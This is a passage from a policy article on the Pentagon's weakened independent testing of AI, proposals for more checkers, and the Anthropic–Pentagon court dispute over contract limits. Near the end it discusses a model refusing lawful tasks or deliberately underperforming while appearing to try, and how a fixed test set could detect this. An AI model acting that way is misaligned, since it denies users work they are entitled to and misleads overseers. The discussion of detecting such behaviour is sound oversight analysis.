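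Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He would accept some failed purchases to get working equipment to troops sooner. This makes sense if the military finds the failures before a battle. Independent testing is one of the main ways to find them, so cutting it can turn acquisition risk back into operational risk.

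### Testers who answer to the people in a hurry

A tester's independence depends on who sets the budget, who hears the bad news and who controls the data. The testing office was strong on all three, but the reorganisation weakened each one. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who ranked roughly level with two-star generals. Their replacements are ordinary staff with a second title, and they will find it harder to tell a general that a favourite program is not ready.

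The Responsible AI Division never had comparable protection. It sits inside the Pentagon's AI office, whose main task is to spread AI. In August 2025 the department moved that office from the deputy secretary to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said the move had helped the office work faster, while some analysts had feared it would bury the AI effort. The bigger concern for verification is that the same under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board. An employee who thinks a tool needs another month of tests now works for the official whose board can waive the requirement. This arrangement makes it easier to suppress a warning, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

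Intelligence agencies may have well-staffed test teams that never appear in public figures. Classified military programs are a particular gap in oversight because the law does not explicitly require the testing office to supervise all of them. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require this.

### Ways to add checkers

Congress could set aside money for testing that the department may not spend on anything else. Hegseth's expected saving of $300 million a year is just over half a percent of the $54 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare in fiscal year 2027. Filling the seven empty posts in the Responsible AI Division would cost about $2 million a year at $250,000 each. Setting aside a fixed percentage of each program's budget would let testing grow with spending, but most of the money would go to testing expensive hardware. A cheap intercept filter can do harm out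 of proportion to its price, so part of the fund should go to the riskiest uses whatever they cost. The experience with fast-track programs suggests that money does little if the staff it pays for then lose their jobs.

A single assurance office with the power to stop a release would settle who is responsible. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman from Nebraska, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department has plenty of principles but too little clarity about who does what. The drawback of a single office is the queue described earlier. It would be better if units ran the routine tests while the central office wrote the methods, audited samples of the units' work, and did the testing itself only for uses that can kill people.

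A reserve of 50 outside experts who each gave 20 days a year would provide only 1,000 days of work, the equivalent of four or five full-time staff. It would be most useful for supplying rare skills, such as electronic warfare or a scarce dialect, and for being ready in an emergency. Its members would need security clearances in advance, which can take most of a year to get, and many will have worked for the vendors whose products they judge.

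Civilian bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain can test a model once on behalf of many agencies. They already have relationships with vendors and with specialists whom the military struggles to hire, though each unit would still have to test the model on its own work. Because their governments fund them, they are independent of the armed forces but not of the politicians who want AI adopted quickly.

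AI can do part of the checking too, and will have to if the number of tools keeps growing. It can rerun old test cases, search logs for anomalies and compare two versions' answers. In the strategy for its own auditors, GAO (2026) sensibly states that AI cannot replace first-hand evidence and direct observation from site visits. GAO also requires a person to review any AI-generated material that informs an audit, and the material must rest on sources a reader can verify.

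A person has to check the checking tool, as with any other system. Suppose it reads 10,000 map entries a day and flags the doubtful ones. Testers can plant wrong entries to see whether it flags them, as they would with human reviewers. Each day, a person also compares 100 randomly chosen unflagged entries with the original field reports. If they find no errors in 20 days, probably fewer than about 0.15% of the unflagged entries are wrong. This takes 100 comparisons a day instead of 10,000, but somebody still has to open the original reports. If a second model did the comparing, a third would have to check the second, and adding more models would not show whether the field reports were genuine.

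The same rule should apply to the Pentagon's reports to Congress, since officials now use AI to draft some of them. If a congressional aide then uses AI to summarise one of these reports, an error in a test result could reach lawmakers without anyone checking it against the test record.

### Who sets the limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute over Anthropic's contract limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons is partly about who has to prove what. The Pentagon insisted that it must be free to put technology it has bought to any lawful use, and that private vendors may not dictate operations.

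The limit on weapons is mainly a question of evidence. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports Anthropic's argument that present models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. Independent testers could examine that claim for particular weapons in particular conditions, and find it true for some and false for others. The limit on surveillance is a matter for law, which no test can settle, because the objection is to the government watching its citizens and would apply even if the model never made a mistake.

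Courts have so far disagreed over the Pentagon's response. Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked the "supply-chain risk" designation provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that the company had no backdoor into models on national security systems. She wrote that its technology was no riskier than "any other 'black box'" model. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* quotes her as saying that the government's assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works.

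On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different legal power. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to block tasks the contract allowed. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

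The two courts' factual points are compatible. A company can train a model to refuse certain tasks before the model goes onto a classified network, even if it has no access to the model afterwards. Any vendor could do the same with each update.

The Pentagon could check for such refusals without trusting anyone's intentions by keeping a set of 300 lawful tasks that it needs a model to do and running them on every new version. If the model refuses none, its refusal rate on tasks like those is probably below 1%. A model that deliberately did a task badly while appearing to try would be much harder to catch, though comparing it with its predecessor and with other vendors' models would help. Lin's remark about black boxes is a reason to run these checks on the models of all eight vendors with products on classified networks.

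If Anthropic has no access to its models on classified networks, it probably cannot see whether the military respects a limit on their use there, so it would have to rely on the military's assurances or on restrictions trained into the model.

The Pentagon has the better case on who should decide. Elected governments answer for the use of force, and a commander cannot plan around a tool whose permitted uses depend on a company's current management. But Anthropic knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, so its warning is evidence, even though the company also has a reputation to protect. The department could overrule such a warning by testing the weapon first and letting independent staff judge the result. Instead it wants the limits removed while it has fewer people to do that testing. Its conduct also suggests that it did not fear sabotage very much. The Week's *Judge sides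 with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that it was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran in March, after the designation.

### Is governance a blocker?

Hegseth complained in a speech in January that the department worked on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". The department's record on responsible AI partly supports him. Five years after the deputy secretary set out the tenets, nearly half of the planned tasks were incomplete, and a council that did not meet for most of a year is unlikely to have protected anyone. Rules that produce meetings and forms but no test results slow adoption without making it safer.

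His critics reply that trusted tests speed adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as AI that works in operations. GAO similarly warned that the shortage of responsible-AI staff could slow AI fielding, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

In MeriTalk's 2025 survey of Pentagon IT leaders, *The Pentagon’s Push From Lab to Operational AI*, 43% named governance and compliance among the reasons that projects stall, but 44% named poor planning for cybersecurity, and 37% reported difficulty validating models in classified settings. Only 27% of agencies had an approved framework for governing AI, so some respondents who blamed governance may have been waiting for rules that did not exist, or for someone with the authority to approve their projects.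 The survey measures opinions, so it cannot show how long any of these obstacles delayed projects.

Both claims are probably right about different kinds of governance. A third signature on a form that nobody reads is a blocker, while a shared test set that gives results in a week removes one by letting a commander approve the tool without a committee. Testing earlier would also help. GAO recommended in December 2025 that programs involve testers from the start and test in repeated short rounds, with user feedback throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026, according to Warren and Norcross, it had acted on none of them.

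The testing office was analysing its own workload in June. Congress has been negotiating the defence act for fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*, and lawmakers could use the act to put fast-track and classified programs explicitly under the office's supervision. The Pentagon's next budget request will show whether it is asking for enough testers to supervise them.
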